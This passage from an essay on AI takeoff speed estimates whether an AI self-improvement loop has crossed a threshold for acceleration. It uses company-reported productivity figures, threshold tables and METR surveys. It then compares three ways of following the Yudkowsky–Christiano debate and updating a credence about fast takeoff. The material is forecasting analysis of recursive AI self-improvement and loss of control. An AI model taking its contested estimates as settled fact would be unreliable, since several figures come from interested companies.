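The best estimate Cunningham and colleagues could make was that productivity rises by 9 per cent for each point that a model's score rises. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than one the company released in February 2025, when the effect of AI on programmers' productivity was still unclear. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to be about nine times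 as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and they think that the effect of each point is increasing. The latest point could therefore be worth much more than the first. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the growth rates in the first term:

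| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Gain needed from each point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 25% |

The first row is their calculation. The second uses a higher estimate of algorithmic progress, which they also cite, and would put 9 per cent above the threshold. The third assumes that research effort grew sixfold each year instead of threefold. That is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The result is therefore better evidence that the loop is near the threshold than that it is below it.

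Two of the paper's authors say much the same in a note for the research organisation METR (2026). They describe the calculation as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They discuss several things that might stop one, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Even a loop above the threshold might not cause a takeoff that lasts only weeks. Progress could accelerate over several years, or stop once researchers had used up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities, such as making AI training more efficient, from the broad abilities that most jobs require. AI might get much better at improving its own code without getting much better at running a hospital.

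Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's engineers went from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write whole files. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI showing how much the company's researchers spend on AI each day. Each figure in the table comes from the company it describes.

| What the company reports | Company | What it leaves open |
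|---|---|---|
| Staff say that AI makes them about 4 times as productive | Anthropic | People may misjudge their own productivity |
| Each engineer adds about 8 times as much code a day as in 2024 | Anthropic | More code may not mean more progress |
| AI made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 | Anthropic | The decisions may not represent research as a whole |
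| Coding by AI takes up 100 times as large a share of research computing as six months earlier | OpenAI | This is a cost, and the starting share may have been tiny |
| The median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August | OpenAI | Researchers may have switched to a more expensive model |

At $600 a day, a researcher would spend $150,000 on AI in 250 working days. A company that spends this much presumably thinks the AI is valuable, but the figure doesn't show how much faster its models are improving. Evidence from outside the companies is more modest. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier METR experiment found that AI made experienced programmers slower, although the experiment used tools from early 2025.

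There are also a few forecasts of acceleration. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 8 per cent, that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would accelerate threefold by 2029. The owner's 0.10 lies between these numbers, but it is a credence in a different event, because progress could become three times as fast and AI could still take years to go from human ability to far beyond it.

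### Three ways to follow the debate

Suppose that Asha reads everything, Martin reads a current summary and follows the measurements, and Clare suspends judgment.

Asha can explain why Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree, which of their assumptions have already failed, and how a threefold acceleration differs from a takeoff in a week. She can also correct second-hand accounts. The retrospective, for example, says Hanson puts the chance of "doom" from AI below 1 per cent. Commenters pointed out that he expects AI to replace humanity eventually but doesn't consider this a disaster.

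All this reading should help Asha understand the uncertainty better, but it won't justify a precise credence. Alexander has followed the debate since 2008 and still gives a wide range. In *My AI Opinions*, he estimates the time between AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge work and AI that is obviously smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields. He gives a 25 per cent chance that it will be less than a year, 50 per cent that it will be less than four years, and 75 per cent that it will be less than ten. He says he doesn't know how fast self-improvement will go, and doesn't think anyone else does either. On the dates, he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

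She should change her mind when something happens that would be unlikely if one of the arguments were right. If companies stopped adding computing power and their AI still improved just as fast, she should move towards the view of Yudkowsky, who thought algorithms mattered most. If progress stalled instead, she should move away from his view. Several years of economic growth at 20 per cent would be strong evidence for Christiano's kind of slow takeoff.

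Martin could read METR's short note and the opening and discussion of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues in an evening. He could then defend the claim that the loop exists, is getting stronger, and is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but he may not be able to explain why algorithms might matter more than hardware. He also depends on whoever wrote his summary, so he should read a second summary by someone who disagrees with the first.

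Martin is best placed to say in advance what would change his mind. Suppose he thinks that an independent study in the next year has a 60 per cent chance of finding the loop above the threshold if fast takeoff is coming, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If the study does find this, his credence should rise from 0.10 to 0.25. Otherwise it should fall to about 0.053. At either credence the owner should still buy the precaution for 1 unit, but if it cost 2 units, it would be worth buying only at 0.25. Another figure from an AI company should change Martin's credence less than an independent study would, because the companies choose what to publish.

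Clare can defend saying that she hasn't made up her mind, and Alexander's admission supports her. But she would need to look at the evidence before claiming that it is evenly balanced, and she still has to decide about a precaution while she suspends judgment. If she is suspending because she thinks nobody could ever learn anything about takeoff, the attempt to measure the loop is a reason to think again. Researchers have named the quantities they need, and AI companies could publish many of them. If she is only waiting for better evidence, she should decide now what would count as better, because if she can't think of anything that would end her suspension, she is treating the question as closed. An independent measurement of how much each new model speeds up research would be a good choice.

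Some parts of this reading go out of date much faster than others. The question of whether improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them has hardly changed since 2008, so Asha's reading about it should remain useful for years. The 2023 retrospective has held up less well. It said that AIs weren't independent enough to exchange what they had learned, but AI agents now do much of the coding at the companies that build them. Martin's numbers go out of date fastest. The spending in OpenAI's chart was about $150 a day in early July 2026 and had roughly quadrupled by the end of August, only weeks after METR published its note. He should check the measurements every few months, and Clare should check at least as often if she is suspending judgment because there isn't enough evidence yet.

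People's positions change too. Chivers notes that Christiano, who recently warned about losing control of AI, had long expected a gradual takeoff that people could make safe. His warning doesn't imply that he now agrees with Yudkowsky about takeoff speed, since a gradual takeoff can also be dangerous and may already have begun. But someone who stopped reading in 2021 and remembered him as the reassuring side of the debate would now underestimate how worried he is.
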